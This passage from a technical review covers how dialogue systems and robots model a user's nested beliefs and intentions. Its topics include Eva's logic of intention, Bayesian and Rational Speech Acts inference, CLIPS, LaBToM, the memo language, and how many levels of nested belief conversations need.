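I_H (there is an x such that B_H reason(x))

R finds the answer in its own plan. Each line in the following outline gives the reason for the next:

1. I_H (H is vaccinated)
2. I_R (H is vaccinated)
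3. I_R (R knows whether H is eligible)
4. I_R (there is an x such that B_R age(x))
5. R asks, "How old are you?"

Line 4 would be a useless explanation, because H already knows that someone who asks her age wants to know it. Line 1 would be useless too, because H knows that she wants to be vaccinated. R has to consider what H believes and pick the lowest goal in the plan that would be new to her. That is line 3, so R explains that it has to find out whether she is eligible for the vaccine. Cohen and Galescu leave a general theory of what counts as obvious to future work.

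R still doesn't know how old H is, so line 4 is still one of its goals. It therefore adds, "Sorry to have to ask again, but how old are you?" R returns to the question because the goal persists, so no programmer had to write a rule for returning to this particular question after an interruption. When R has several things to say, it always starts with apologies and sympathetic remarks, then gives confirmations and explanations, and ends with any question that H has to answer.

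H says that she is 45. R asks for her occupation, H again asks why, and R explains that it needs to know whether she is an essential worker. She is a teacher, and R tells her that she is eligible.

Other collaborative systems have had trouble with this kind of question. Ferguson and Allen (2007), at the University of Rochester, describe an agent that reasons about what it and others are doing and what they ought to do. COGENT, a later system from the same group, could justify its answers, but according to Cohen and Galescu it couldn't respond to "why do you ask?" It also used a separate component to model users' beliefs.

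### Asking what H wants

H now needs an appointment. R could simply book one, but the description of that action records that it benefits the user, so R must first find out whether H wants R to do it. Let "booked" mean that R has made H an appointment. R's goal is:

I_R (B_R I_H booked or B_R not-I_H booked)

In words, R intends to know whether H intends R to make the appointment. It asks, "Would you like me to make an appointment at a covid vaccination center?" When H says yes, R adopts the goal of booking one, with H's goal as its reason, so it can drop the booking if she changes her mind.

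R then needs a date. Let booked(x) mean that R has made H an appointment for date x. The goal behind "What date would you like the appointment?" is:

I_R (there is an x such that B_R I_H booked(x))

The position of "there is an x" matters here too. If it came before I_R, R would already have a particular date in mind and would be trying to learn that H wanted that date. If it came after I_H, R would be trying to learn only that H wanted an appointment on some date or other, which R already knows.

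Before asking, R must believe that H has a date in mind. R assumes by default that people know what they want. If H says "I don't know", R records that the assumption fails in this case and doesn't ask her again. If she says "Ask Mary", R can ask Mary.

A security question needs one more operator. Suppose R has H's date of birth on file and wants to check that the caller really is H. An ordinary question would be pointless, because R already knows the date. What R wants to know is what the caller thinks the date is:

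I_R (there is an x such that B_R B_H birthday(x))

Cohen and Galescu treat such questions as a separate speech act. A planner without nested beliefs would have no reason to ask one, because its goal of knowing the date is already met.

### "Not before 11am"

Most task-oriented dialogue systems of the time worked with "intents" and "slots". The intent is the action the user wants, such as reserving a table, and the slots are its details, such as the date and time. The system asks for each missing detail and stores the answer.

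Cohen and Galescu point out that this fails when the system asks, "What time do you want the reservation?" and the user answers, "Not before 11am." The slot takes a single value, such as 7 pm, but the user has given a condition.

For Eva, a slot is the x in a goal to know something. If booked(x) now means an appointment at time x, H's answer changes R's goal to this:

I_R (there is an x such that B_R I_H (booked(x) and x is not before 11))

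The goal isn't achieved yet, because R still doesn't know which time H wants. R also withdraws its assumption that H has an exact time in mind. It can then suggest a time for H to accept or turn down, so they fill the slot together. In the vaccination dialogue, for example, H asks for "Monday the earliest time available", and R finds that this is 9 am and offers to book it.

The condition has to come after I_H. Otherwise R would record only that the appointment will be no earlier than 11, perhaps because the clinic opens then. If the clinic started opening at 8, R might offer H an appointment at 8:30.

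Storing whole formulas also saves developers some work. Cohen and Galescu compare Eva with a planning system from IBM that represents knowledge of a destination with the single symbol "have_destination". The symbol doesn't specify who knows the destination, so the IBM system can't represent that the user knows it but the system doesn't. The IBM system also needs separate speech acts for asking about the destination, the source and the departure time, whereas Eva uses one kind of question for all of them.

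Large language models can handle "not before 11am" without slots, so this example is a weaker argument for Eva than it was in 2023. The formula is still useful because it records whose wish it is. In Cohen and Galescu's example, John wants to know whether Mary knows the date on which Sue wants to eat. A system that represents this can ask Mary and won't confuse Sue's wishes with John's.

### Keeping the formulas short

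Formulas with many operators are hard to search and compare, so R shortens them before storing them.

| R is about to store | R stores instead |
|---|---|
| B_a B_a p | B_a p |
| B_a I_a p | I_a p |
| I_a I_a p | I_a p |
| I_a (p and q) | I_a p, and separately I_a q |

The first three rules apply only when both operators belong to the same agent. B_R B_H open stays as it is, since H may be wrong about the window. In the third rule, R would hold a contradiction if it kept both the long and short versions. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that what it wants isn't true yet, so an agent with the goal of having a goal would have to believe that it lacked that goal.

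One further shortcut does remove another agent's operator. When H speaks, R records that she wants R to believe that she wants the effect of her speech act. For an appointment on Monday, this is I_H B_R I_H monday, which shortens to I_H monday if R trusts H. With B_R in front, the longer version has the same form as the formula that distinguished H's request to close the window from a mere wish, so R holds that formula only briefly before discarding it. Eva could still tell a request from a guess about H's wishes, because it keeps a separate log of who said what and which speech act it was.

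If R doesn't trust H, it keeps the long formula and needn't conclude that she really has the goal. It can go on talking to her without doing what she asks.

### What R doesn't assume

Eva's INFORM lists B_R p as its effect, which is stronger than the B_R B_H p that Cohen and Perrault used. R doesn't assume that this effect occurs, because a statement can fail in many ways. When H says "The window's open", R records only that she wants R to believe it (I_H B_R open). Whether R does believe it depends on what else R knows and whether it trusts her.

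This avoids most of the problems caused by mistakes and lies, but it still fails for the person testing a microphone, who doesn't want R to believe anything. Cohen and Galescu suggest that Eva could store even the speaker's goal as a default, and withdraw it if the speaker turns out to be insincere.

R is equally cautious about its own actions. When it asks a card company's computer to charge H's card, it does not yet believe that H has paid. If the charge fails, R drops the intention to charge that card, tells H what went wrong, and keeps the goal of completing the purchase. It can then ask her for another card.

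### Could Eva close the window?

Perrault and Allen's rules couldn't get from "It's cold in here" to "H wants it warmer" without extra knowledge about the situation. Eva has a rule for this kind of step. Developers pair bad states with good ones, and if H believes she is in a bad state, R infers that she wants the corresponding good one. For example, if H believes she has lost her phone, R infers that she wants to have found it.

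If a developer added "cold" and "warm" to the list, R could infer I_H warm from H's remark and look for actions that make the room warmer. Closing the window and turning up the heating would both qualify, so R would intend to do one or the other. If the descriptions of these actions recorded that they benefit the user, R would ask H before doing anything. Asking "Would you like me to close the window?" seems about right for someone shivering in a draught. In the wine cellar, though, the same rule would lead R to offer its guests heating, unless a developer had anticipated that case.

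### Limits

Cohen and Galescu say that what Eva most needs is a tool that lets developers supply the descriptions of actions. Writing them by hand is slow, and it is easy to get them wrong. In one version of the eligibility rule, a person qualifies in any of three ways:

- She is over 65.
- She is between 45 and 64 and cares for someone disabled.
- She is under 45 and an essential worker.

Nobody aged exactly 65 can qualify under this rule. The 45-year-old teacher in the sample dialogue couldn't qualify either, unless she cared for someone disabled. Elsewhere the paper puts the age limit for essential workers at 50 or 55. R would apply such a rule without detecting a problem, and if H asked, it would accurately explain its reasons to her.

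Eva's reasoning also has gaps. Eva runs on Prolog, a programming language whose rules work in one direction. Given "If the heating is on, the window is closed" and the fact that the window is open, R can't conclude that the heating is off. Cohen and Galescu don't claim that Eva can derive everything that follows from its beliefs. They do believe that its conclusions are sound "relative to the approximations" they have made, but that is a substantial qualification. One approximation is the rule that splits I_a (p and q) in two. If H wants the window open and the room warm at the same time, the split would allow R to air the room in the morning, heat it in the evening, and count both goals as achieved.

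The 2023 paper doesn't report how often Eva understands people or whether they like using it. Cohen and Galescu considered competitive evaluation premature. They wanted to answer critics who thought the logic of intention was too complex to run a real-time conversation, and one working system is enough for that. But we can't tell from it how Eva would do with users who stray from the sample dialogue.

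Eva uses one language model for parsing, and others can rephrase the stilted sentences it generates. Cohen and Galescu didn't let language models decide what to say, arguing that the models aren't sensitive to what the system intends to convey and may produce false statements. As further evidence, they quote a conversation with the newly released ChatGPT, which wrote that plan-based systems follow a script, accepted their correction, and then repeated the claim in the next paragraph. Models have improved so much since then that this conversation is weak evidence of what a current one would do in Eva's place.

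A newer model could replace the parser without changing the rest of the system, since the rules need only a formula to start from. Replacing the rules would change much more. R can explain its question about H's age because it stores the plan that produced the question, along with the reasons for it. A model that went straight from H's words to a reply would have no such plan to consult. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a system that learns to revise its own output by anticipating how the user will respond. This also requires some model of the user, but the model needn't contain anything a developer could read as B_R I_H p.

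## Probabilistic models of what a speaker wants

When H says "It's cold in here", she may want the window closed or the heating on, or she may just be making conversation. R can believe that one of these is true without knowing what to do. Rule-based plan inference rates the possibilities using weights that designers choose by hand. Probabilistic models replace these weights with how often H has each goal and how likely she would be to say this if she had it, both of which R could estimate from experience.

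Bayes' rule combines them. If g is H's goal, b is what she believes, a is what R has seen her do and u is what she has said, then:

P(g, b | a, u) is proportional to P(g, b) × P(a | g, b) × P(u | g, b)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal and a set of beliefs, given the evidence. The right-hand side multiplies their prior probability by the probability that someone with that goal and those beliefs would act and speak as H did. R computes this product for every combination of goal and beliefs, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This form of the rule assumes that H's actions and words are independent, given her goal and beliefs.

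Suppose H makes her remark and then glances at the window. With made-up numbers, R's estimates might change like this:

| What H wants | Probability at first | Chance of the remark | Probability after the remark | Chance of the glance | Probability after the glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The window closed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The heating on | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Just to chat | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

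Neither piece of evidence proves anything, but together they make the window the best guess.

R has to infer goals and beliefs together, because different combinations can explain the same action. Suppose the window is closed behind a curtain, and H starts walking towards it. She may want it open and believe it's closed, or want it closed and believe it's open. If she mutters "It's freezing", the second combination becomes much more likely, and R can save her the walk by telling her the window is already closed.

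Cognitive scientists call this approach Bayesian theory of mind. It needs a model of how people act on their goals and beliefs. In a common model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the cost of reaching the goal through that action. Under this model, people usually choose efficient actions, and a higher β makes inefficient ones rarer.

### Which blue one?

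Interpreting a speaker also requires a model of how she chooses her words. Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on the table, and H says "Bring me the blue one." Her words fit two of the objects equally well, but she could have said "the circle" if she had wanted the circle, so she probably wants the blue square. The Rational Speech Acts model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, formalizes this reasoning as a probability calculation. *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through the calculation for these three objects and the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle".

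The calculation starts with an imaginary listener who knows only what the words mean. This literal listener divides the probability equally among the objects that fit the words.

| H says | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The speaker chooses a word that would help this listener find the right object. Let L(x | w) be the number in the table for object x and word w. The probability that a speaker who wants x says w is proportional to exp(α × (log L(x | w) − cost of w)). The number α measures how reliably she picks the best word. If α is 1 and all the words have the same cost, the probability is proportional to L(x | w). For the blue circle, L is then 1/2 for "blue" and 1 for "circle", so she says "blue" a third of the time.

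| H wants | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer what this speaker wants. If H is equally likely to want any of the objects, the two objects that "blue" could refer to have probabilities in the ratio 1/2 to 1/3, which gives 0.6 and 0.4.

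| R hears | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each layer corresponds to a nested formula. Let "brought" mean that R has brought H a particular object.

| Layer | Formula | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | B_R I_H brought | 2 |
| Speaker | I_H B_R I_H brought | 3 |
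| Pragmatic listener | B_R I_H B_R I_H brought | 4 |

The last formula only approximately matches the one that distinguished a request from a wish, because its R is the literal listener, who is simpler than the real R. The model also assumes that H is addressing R and wants one of the objects, so it can't help R decide whether she has made a request.

The figure of 0.6 depends on several assumptions. With α at 4, it rises to about 0.89. If instead H is twice as likely to want the circle as either square, it falls to 0.43, so R should bring the circle.

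The figure also depends on the list of alternative phrases. If H could just as easily have said "the blue square", then "the blue one" is weaker evidence that she wanted the square, and the figure again falls to 0.43. Adding "the blue circle" to the list brings it back to 0.56. Penalties for longer phrases would reduce these effects, but the modeller has to choose the penalties too.

People don't always weigh alternatives this way. In *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025) told participants that a simple computer program chose its messages at random from the true ones. In the key trials, the message "green" fitted both a green square and a green triangle. The program had no message for "square", so it always described the square as "green", but it described the triangle as "green" only half the time. The probability that "green"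 referred to the square was therefore 2/3.

Most of the 79 participants in the analysis answered 50/50 instead. Only one came close enough to 2/3 in the first round for the researchers to classify the answers as correct. Making some participants list every true message for each object didn't help, although they made the lists accurately.

When the speaker is another adult, most people do prefer the object that has no better description. Mayn and colleagues conclude that people readily reason about a speaker's intentions but not about the probabilities of alternative messages. Rational Speech Acts can't separate the two, because any listener in the model who considers the speaker also weighs the alternatives correctly. That is a problem for the model as an account of human psychology, but R could still use it, since the calculation is correct if the assumptions about H are correct.

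### Combining an instruction with what H is doing

R can often both see what H is doing and hear what she says. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that uses both kinds of evidence. In the main test, a person in a maze wants one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens doors of its own colour. The person asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys.

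CLIPS takes the role of R and chooses a key as follows:

1. For each gem, it plans how H and R could reach it together.
2. It calculates how probable H's moves so far are under each plan.
3. It calculates how probable her sentence is, assuming that she mentions a few important actions from the plan. A language model estimates how likely she would be to express them in these words.
4. It multiplies these probabilities by the prior probability of the plan.
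5. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all the plans.

R must leave its own actions out of the evidence. If R has been standing still and treats that as part of H's plan, it will conclude that she wants a gem she can reach without help.

Averaging over plans lets R help without knowing which gem H wants. In one problem, H asks R to unlock a red door when there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS opens that one. A robot that acted only on definite beliefs about H's goal would have no reason to prefer that door.

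Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and on 25 in a simulated home. In one of the household problems, H puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?", leaving R to work out that she needs three of each. The researchers also showed the maze problems to 100 people, each of whom judged 15. This table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal:

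| Method | Maze | Home |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| H's words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| H's actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| People | 0.67 | Not tested |

A perfect score was impossible because the evidence sometimes fit several goals. CLIPS's judgments in the maze also correlated with people's, at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for how to help. One baseline was GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. It gave the true goal a probability of 0.29, which is now only of historical interest.

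Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, CLIPS, avoids deep nesting by assuming that H plans for both agents and expects R to carry out its part of the plan. R therefore needs only probabilities for what H intends, including what she intends R to do. This works well when H is giving an instruction, but CLIPS cannot represent H wanting something without asking for it. Both agents also see the whole maze, so H has no false beliefs to correct.

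CLIPS considers every possible goal, plan and command, which would take too long in a real house. It can't ask "Which red key?" because its method for choosing actions ignores what R might learn from them. Eva, the booking assistant, asks the user whenever its confidence in its best guess falls below a threshold. A better assistant would compare the burden of asking with the harm of a mistake.

### Scoring sentences about beliefs

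In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) examined whether people's judgments about what others believe are a matter of degree. They showed 100 people animations of a player in a similar maze, with some keys hidden in boxes, and asked them to rate statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." A Bayesian model's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.92. A logical model given the location of every key, which judged each statement either true or false, correlated at 0.64. A logical model without those locations could not prove any of the statements, so it rated them all false.

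The player in that study always knew where the keys were. The same group's next model, LaBToM, allows for a player who is unsure or mistaken. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), a language model translates each English sentence into a formula, which sets a condition on the probabilities the player assigns. Let Pr(p) be the probability that the player assigns to p.

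| Sentence | Condition |
|---|---|
| The player believes that p | Pr(p) is at least 0.75 |
| The player is certain that p | Pr(p) is at least 0.95 |
| The player thinks that p might be true | Pr(p) is at least 0.20 |
| The player thinks that p is likelier than q | Pr(p) is greater than Pr(q) |
| The player knows that p | Pr(p) is at least 0.75, and p is true |

LaBToM infers the player's probabilities from the player's moves. The observer may be unsure what those probabilities are, and this uncertainty is separate from the player's own. In the window story, R could be 60% sure that H is at least 75% sure that the window is open. R could also be almost certain that H has no idea whether it is open.

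In one scenario, the player walks away from box 3, which suggests a belief that box 3 is empty. But after finding box 2 empty, the player turns back towards box 3. Both people and LaBToM then lower their ratings for "The player believes that box 3 is empty." They also lower their ratings for the claim that the player initially believed this, but by less. The player may initially have thought that box 3 was empty, or only that box 2 was less likely to be empty. A yes-or-no belief about each box couldn't represent the second possibility.

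Ying and colleagues collected natural sentences by having 42 people watch such scenes and describe what the player believed. They had 469 statements after excluding some participants and sentences. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated a selection of these statements. LaBToM's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.76. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version that assumed the player was always right, and 0.40 for one in which the player just moved closer to the gem without planning to fetch keys. It was 0.52 at best for GPT-4o, the better of two 2024 language models used as baselines, but this result, too, is weak evidence about current models.

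The researchers chose the thresholds to fit the ratings, so 0.75 describes how these participants used "believes" in this game and isn't a general definition. A small language model produced a correct formula for 91% of sentences when the formulas contained words like "believes" and "might", but only 42% when it had to write the probability conditions directly, even though the two notations can express the same things. Belief operators are thus useful even in a system that ultimately computes with probabilities.

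LaBToM doesn't nest one belief operator inside another. It can evaluate what the player believes about a box, but not what the player believes about somebody else's beliefs.

### A programming language for theory of mind

Models like these take a lot of programming, and a model of one situation is little use in another. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced memo, a language for writing such models, in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*. Its basic words include "thinks", "knows", "wants", "chooses" and "observes". In the following program, slightly simplified, R interprets "the blue one".

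| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| `R: thinks[` | Starts R's picture of H |
| `H: chooses(x in Things, wpp=1),` | H wants one of the three things, each equally likely |
| `H: chooses(w in Words, wpp=literal(w, x))` | H picks a word according to how well it would guide a literal listener |
| `]` | Ends R's picture of H |
| `R: observes [H.w] is blue` | R hears "blue" and applies Bayes' rule |
| `return R[Pr[H.x == blue_square]]` | Gives R's probability that H wants the blue square, which is 0.6 |

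Here "wpp" stands for "with probability proportional to", and `literal` looks up the numbers in the literal listener's table. A programmer can nest "thinks" to any depth.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing that a person's theory of mind is itself something like a programming language, and that thinking about a particular situation means writing a program in it. This would explain how one fixed ability can cover any number of people and any depth of nesting. Facts about mazes or coloured blocks come from outside the language, as `literal` does here.

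On this view, what the language forbids is also part of the theory. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali at a bar but doesn't know which one he will choose. A careless programmer might have her go to the bar where Ali really is, instead of the one where she thinks he is most likely to be. WebPPL, an older language for probabilistic models, runs this faulty program and predicts that the two will almost certainly meet. The memo compiler rejects the program because it makes Zoe act on a choice she doesn't know. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, models in memo can be up to three times shorter than before, and some run at least 3,000 times faster.

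Chandra and colleagues also describe "memo-junior", a version of memo without "thinks" and "observes". Suppose a child learns that a sweets box contains a pencil, and has to guess what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. A programmer using memo can write that the friend thinks the box contains sweets, but the closest they can get in memo-junior is that the friend "knows" the contents. The memo-junior program therefore predicts that the friend will say "a pencil", as three-year-olds typically do.

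The comparison is neat but weak evidence, since any theory without false beliefs would make this prediction. Chandra and colleagues add that "knows" is simpler to implement than "thinks", which fits evidence that children understand knowledge before belief. However, this difference in simplicity could come from memo's design and reveal nothing about children.

A more practical result for R is that a language model can write the programs. In one demonstration, Travis looks up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends, then buys a plane ticket from San Diego. The task is to infer whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. DeepSeek v4 listed the nine campuses, estimated how worthwhile it would be to drive, take the train or fly to each, and wrote a memo program. The result was that he probably doesn't, since Irvine is an easy drive away. A similar system could list the window,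 the heating and a blanket as possible reasons for H's remark, and use memo for the inference. Its answer would still depend on the quality of the list and the estimates.

### When H isn't trying to tell R anything

R can also go wrong by assuming that H has thought about R more than she has. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study a robot that learns what people want by watching them. A literal human acts to get what she wants, while a pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach a literal robot what she wants. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching.

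Suppose R wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees H take the pavement. A literal H who doesn't mind people walking on the grass would take each route half the time. If R initially thought the grass was equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, a literal R now puts the probability that it is forbidden at 2/3. A pedagogic H would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a pedagogic R concludes that it is certainly forbidden. That conclusion is far too strong if H was just walking home.

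Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any task in which the human and the robot share the same payoff:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | Third | Second |
| Pedagogic robot | Last | First |

Ties are possible. The proof takes three steps:

1. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so first place is at least as good as second.
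2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, so second is at least as good as third.
3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so third is at least as good as last.

A pedagogic robot therefore does better than a literal one if the human is teaching in the way it assumes, but worse if she isn't teaching. Taking a teacher literally is a safer mistake than assuming that someone is teaching when she isn't.

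Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others carried a penalty. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would share in the learner's winnings. The robot had to work out which colours were safe. The literal robot did better with both groups, though its lead with the people who were trying to teach was not statistically significant.

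One reason is that not everyone asked to teach does so. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of them. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell only to about 90%, still better than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately isn't necessarily better for inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, restated here with H's remarks. On three occasions she wanted the window closed, and she said "It's draughty" twice and "It's cold" once. On six occasions she wanted the heating on, and she said "It's cold" twice and "The radiator's off" four times.

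A model that matches these frequencies gives "It's cold" a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so if R treats the goals as equally common, it learns nothing about H's goal from the remark. A less accurate model, which raises this probability to 2/3 when H wants heating, leads R to favour heating by two to one. These odds happen to be correct, since H wanted heating two of the three times she said "It's cold". R gets them right because the model's error cancels out R's mistake of treating the goals as equally common.

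R could also treat the depth of H's reasoning as unknown. In *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a level-0 agent acts by a simple rule or at random, and an agent at each higher level responds to the levels below. R starts with an estimate a/b of the average level. After m rounds, its new estimate is (a + the sum of the observed levels) / (b + m). If a and b are both 2 and R observes levels 0, 0 and 1, its estimate drops from 1 to 0.6. But R has to identify H's level in each round, and a remark like "the blue one" could come from a speaker at any of several levels. Zhu and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

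Someone who says "Close the window" to R is obviously trying to tell it something, so R is more at risk of assuming too much when it interprets shivers, glances and half-heard complaints. Milli and Dragan's ranking is another reason for a household robot to be wary of Perrault and Allen's preference for lifted rules.

### Where logic and probability part ways

If belief means a probability of at least 0.75, axiom K no longer holds. Suppose H is 80% sure that the shop is open and 80% sure that it has bread, and the two are independent. She believes each, but she is only 64% sure of both, so she doesn't believe that the shop is open and has bread. This may describe H realistically, but it means that R can't freely combine the beliefs it attributes to her, as it can in the logic of belief.

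Thresholds don't remove logical omniscience either. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, however hard the implication is to see. Ying and colleagues list people's limited grasp of logical implications among the things LaBToM leaves out.

The logic of intention also provides commitment, which these probabilistic models lack. If R's probability that H wants the window closed, and not the heating on, moves between 0.55 and 0.45, a robot that always pursued the likeliest goal would keep switching between the two. Counting the time and effort of turning back would help, but persistent goals are designed to prevent such switching. The probabilistic models also lose common belief, since a fixed-point formula covers every level of nesting, whereas Rational Speech Acts stops at whatever layer the modeller chooses.

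Probability lets R combine weak clues, allow for people's lapses and consider how much harm a mistake would do. If closing the window is easy to undo, a probability of 0.6 that H wants it closed may be enough to act on. If the paint on the frame is wet, R should ask first at that same probability. Without numbers of some kind, an R that used logic would believe in both cases that H may want the window closed.

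Eva uses probabilities to choose an interpretation and logic to act on it. Once R stores I_H closed as a plain belief, it no longer has a record of how doubtful that belief was. If R drew three conclusions in a row, each with a probability of 0.8 given the one before, and stored each as a belief, it would treat all three as settled, although the chance that all three are right is only 0.51.

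## How many levels are needed and what they cost

The logic of belief sets no limit on how many operators R can stack, so a designer has to choose one. Cohen and Perrault counted how many levels of belief some ordinary situations take:

| Situation | What R needs to represent | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| R disagrees with H about p | B_R p and B_R B_H not-p | 2 |
| R believes p and has fooled H into thinking otherwise | B_R p and B_R B_H B_R not-p | 3 |
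| R suspects that H believes p and thinks she has fooled R | B_R B_H p and B_R B_H B_R B_H not-p | 4 |

A request also takes four levels, and Strawson's condition on understanding a speaker took seven. Cohen and Perrault saw no upper bound, and Schiffer argued that for any level, someone can construct a conversation that needs one more. But Schiffer's argument doesn't show how often such conversations happen.

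### What conversations use

Mark Lee looked for deep nesting in collections of recorded dialogues. Lee and Wilks report that no exchange seemed to require more than two levels of nested belief. When speakers misjudged what they had in common, they quickly fixed it with corrections and repetitions.

This finding needs careful interpretation because Lee and Wilks's own definition of informing uses deeper nesting. After H informs R that p, H believes that R believes that H's goal is for R to believe p, which takes four operators (B_H B_R I_H B_R p). The dialogues probably show that speakers rarely have to keep the deep levels separate from the shallow ones.

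Taylor and Carletta (1994), in *Limiting nested beliefs in cooperative dialogue*, argue for this with a simulation of the Map Task. In this task, two people have slightly different maps, and one describes a route for the other to draw. Each simulated speaker has three kinds of belief:

- what is on the maps
- what her partner thinks is on the maps
- what her partner thinks she thinks is on the maps

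If she needs a deeper belief, the program works it out from these by assuming that the rest is mutually known.

Two kinds of belief would not be enough. Suppose the follower doesn't understand where the first section of the route goes until the guide explains where a landmark is. The guide doesn't yet know that the follower understands. The follower has to distinguish what he knows from what the guide thinks he knows to see that saying "OK, I've got the first section" would help.

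A fourth kind would rarely help, because people have easier ways to clear up confusion. Taylor and Carletta's example is "I'm not sure you believe I have that palm beach." It is hard to imagine anyone needing to say this, and saying "I do have that palm beach" would clear up the confusion anyway.

Taylor and Carletta's model can't represent some cases that involve secrets. Suppose Ann, who works at Ford, knows about a secret new Escort. Bob, an industrial spy, has found out about the car and her involvement, and Ann has watched him do it through a hidden camera. When he mentions "the new Escort", she could work out that he means the one in the showroom, since he thinks she doesn't know about his spying. The model instead has her ask which car he means. Asking is sensible in a friendly conversation, but it could give her away if she wanted to keep watching him.

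Taylor and Carletta's case rests partly on argument, and the Map Task gives nobody a reason to lie. Still, their three kinds of belief are enough for R in most of the window stories. We can treat "H wants the window closed" as a plain fact, like a landmark on a map:

| What R believes | H asks R to close the window | R overhears H on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| H wants it closed | Yes | Yes |
| H believes that she wants it closed | Yes | Yes |
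| H believes that R believes that she wants it closed | Yes | No |

The last row separates a request from an overheard wish. The same three kinds also work for R when H pours water on the sill, because R believes that she doesn't know it has seen through her. H needs a further level, because her scheme depends on R not knowing that she does know. So a robot that never deceives anyone can manage with fewer levels than a person who is deceiving it.

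Taylor (1995), in *Generating efficient belief models for task-oriented dialogues*, calls the third kind "residual mutual belief". It covers every deeper level at once and becomes undefined if the agent finds evidence that those levels differ. Taylor set out to build a compiler that would turn a description in a full logic of belief into a model with only these three kinds. A theorem prover could derive the right conclusions from the full description, but following a whole dialogue that way took far too much computation. In the simpler model, the designer can't use arbitrary rules of the form "If A believes X, then B believes Y".

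### Building nested beliefs on demand

R could instead have no fixed limit and build each nested belief only when needed. In *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments*, Wilks and Bien (1983) proposed storing a system's information about each person separately and computing one person's view of another from that. The system attributes its own beliefs to other people unless it has evidence that theirs differ. If Frank believes he is a robot, the system has to store that belief, but it doesn't have to store his belief that he has two hands.

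ViewGen, a program that Ballim and Wilks developed from this idea, has two rules for attributing attitudes. Lee and Wilks describe them as follows:

- **Default ascription.** If the system believes something, it attributes that belief to another agent when required, unless there is evidence to the contrary.
- **Stereotypical ascription.** If an agent belongs to a type, such as doctors, the system attributes the attitudes typical of that type, again unless there is evidence to the contrary.

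The default rule applies only to beliefs. People's goals differ too much, so ViewGen gets those from stereotypes or from plan recognition.

Suppose R needs to know what H thinks R believes about the heating. R believes that the heating is on, so it attributes that belief to H. It then supposes that H would likewise attribute her belief to R, which gives B_R B_H B_R heating-on. For the window, R has evidence that H believes it is open, so it starts from her belief instead of its own and concludes that she expects R to agree, which gives B_R B_H B_R open.

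The second conclusion is only a guess. If R was sweeping the floor when H left, H may not know whether R noticed the window. The default rule also attributes too much knowledge to H when R knows something private. If R scratched the floor behind the sofa and nobody saw, R shouldn't assume that H knows, so someone has to mark such beliefs as exceptions.

Wilks and Bien also suggest that the depth should depend on the occasion. Someone listening to an algebra lecture can normally take in the algebra without asking why the lecturer is saying it. In conversation, a hearer normally considers the speaker's point of view. They leave deeper nesting aside, and argue that a plausible system should have limits because people can't follow deeply nested beliefs either.

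### How deep people can go

Psychologists disagree about how many levels people can follow, partly because the tests are hard to design. Most of the studies below count only the characters' mental states. This report also counts the participant's belief about those states, so level five in those studies is depth six here.

van Duijn (2016), in *The lazy mindreader*, recounts the original experiment by Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall, published in 1998. They gave 77 participants five stories with questions about the characters' thoughts and about plain facts. Errors rose steeply at level five for the questions about thoughts, but not for equally complicated questions about facts. Many researchers took this as a natural limit.

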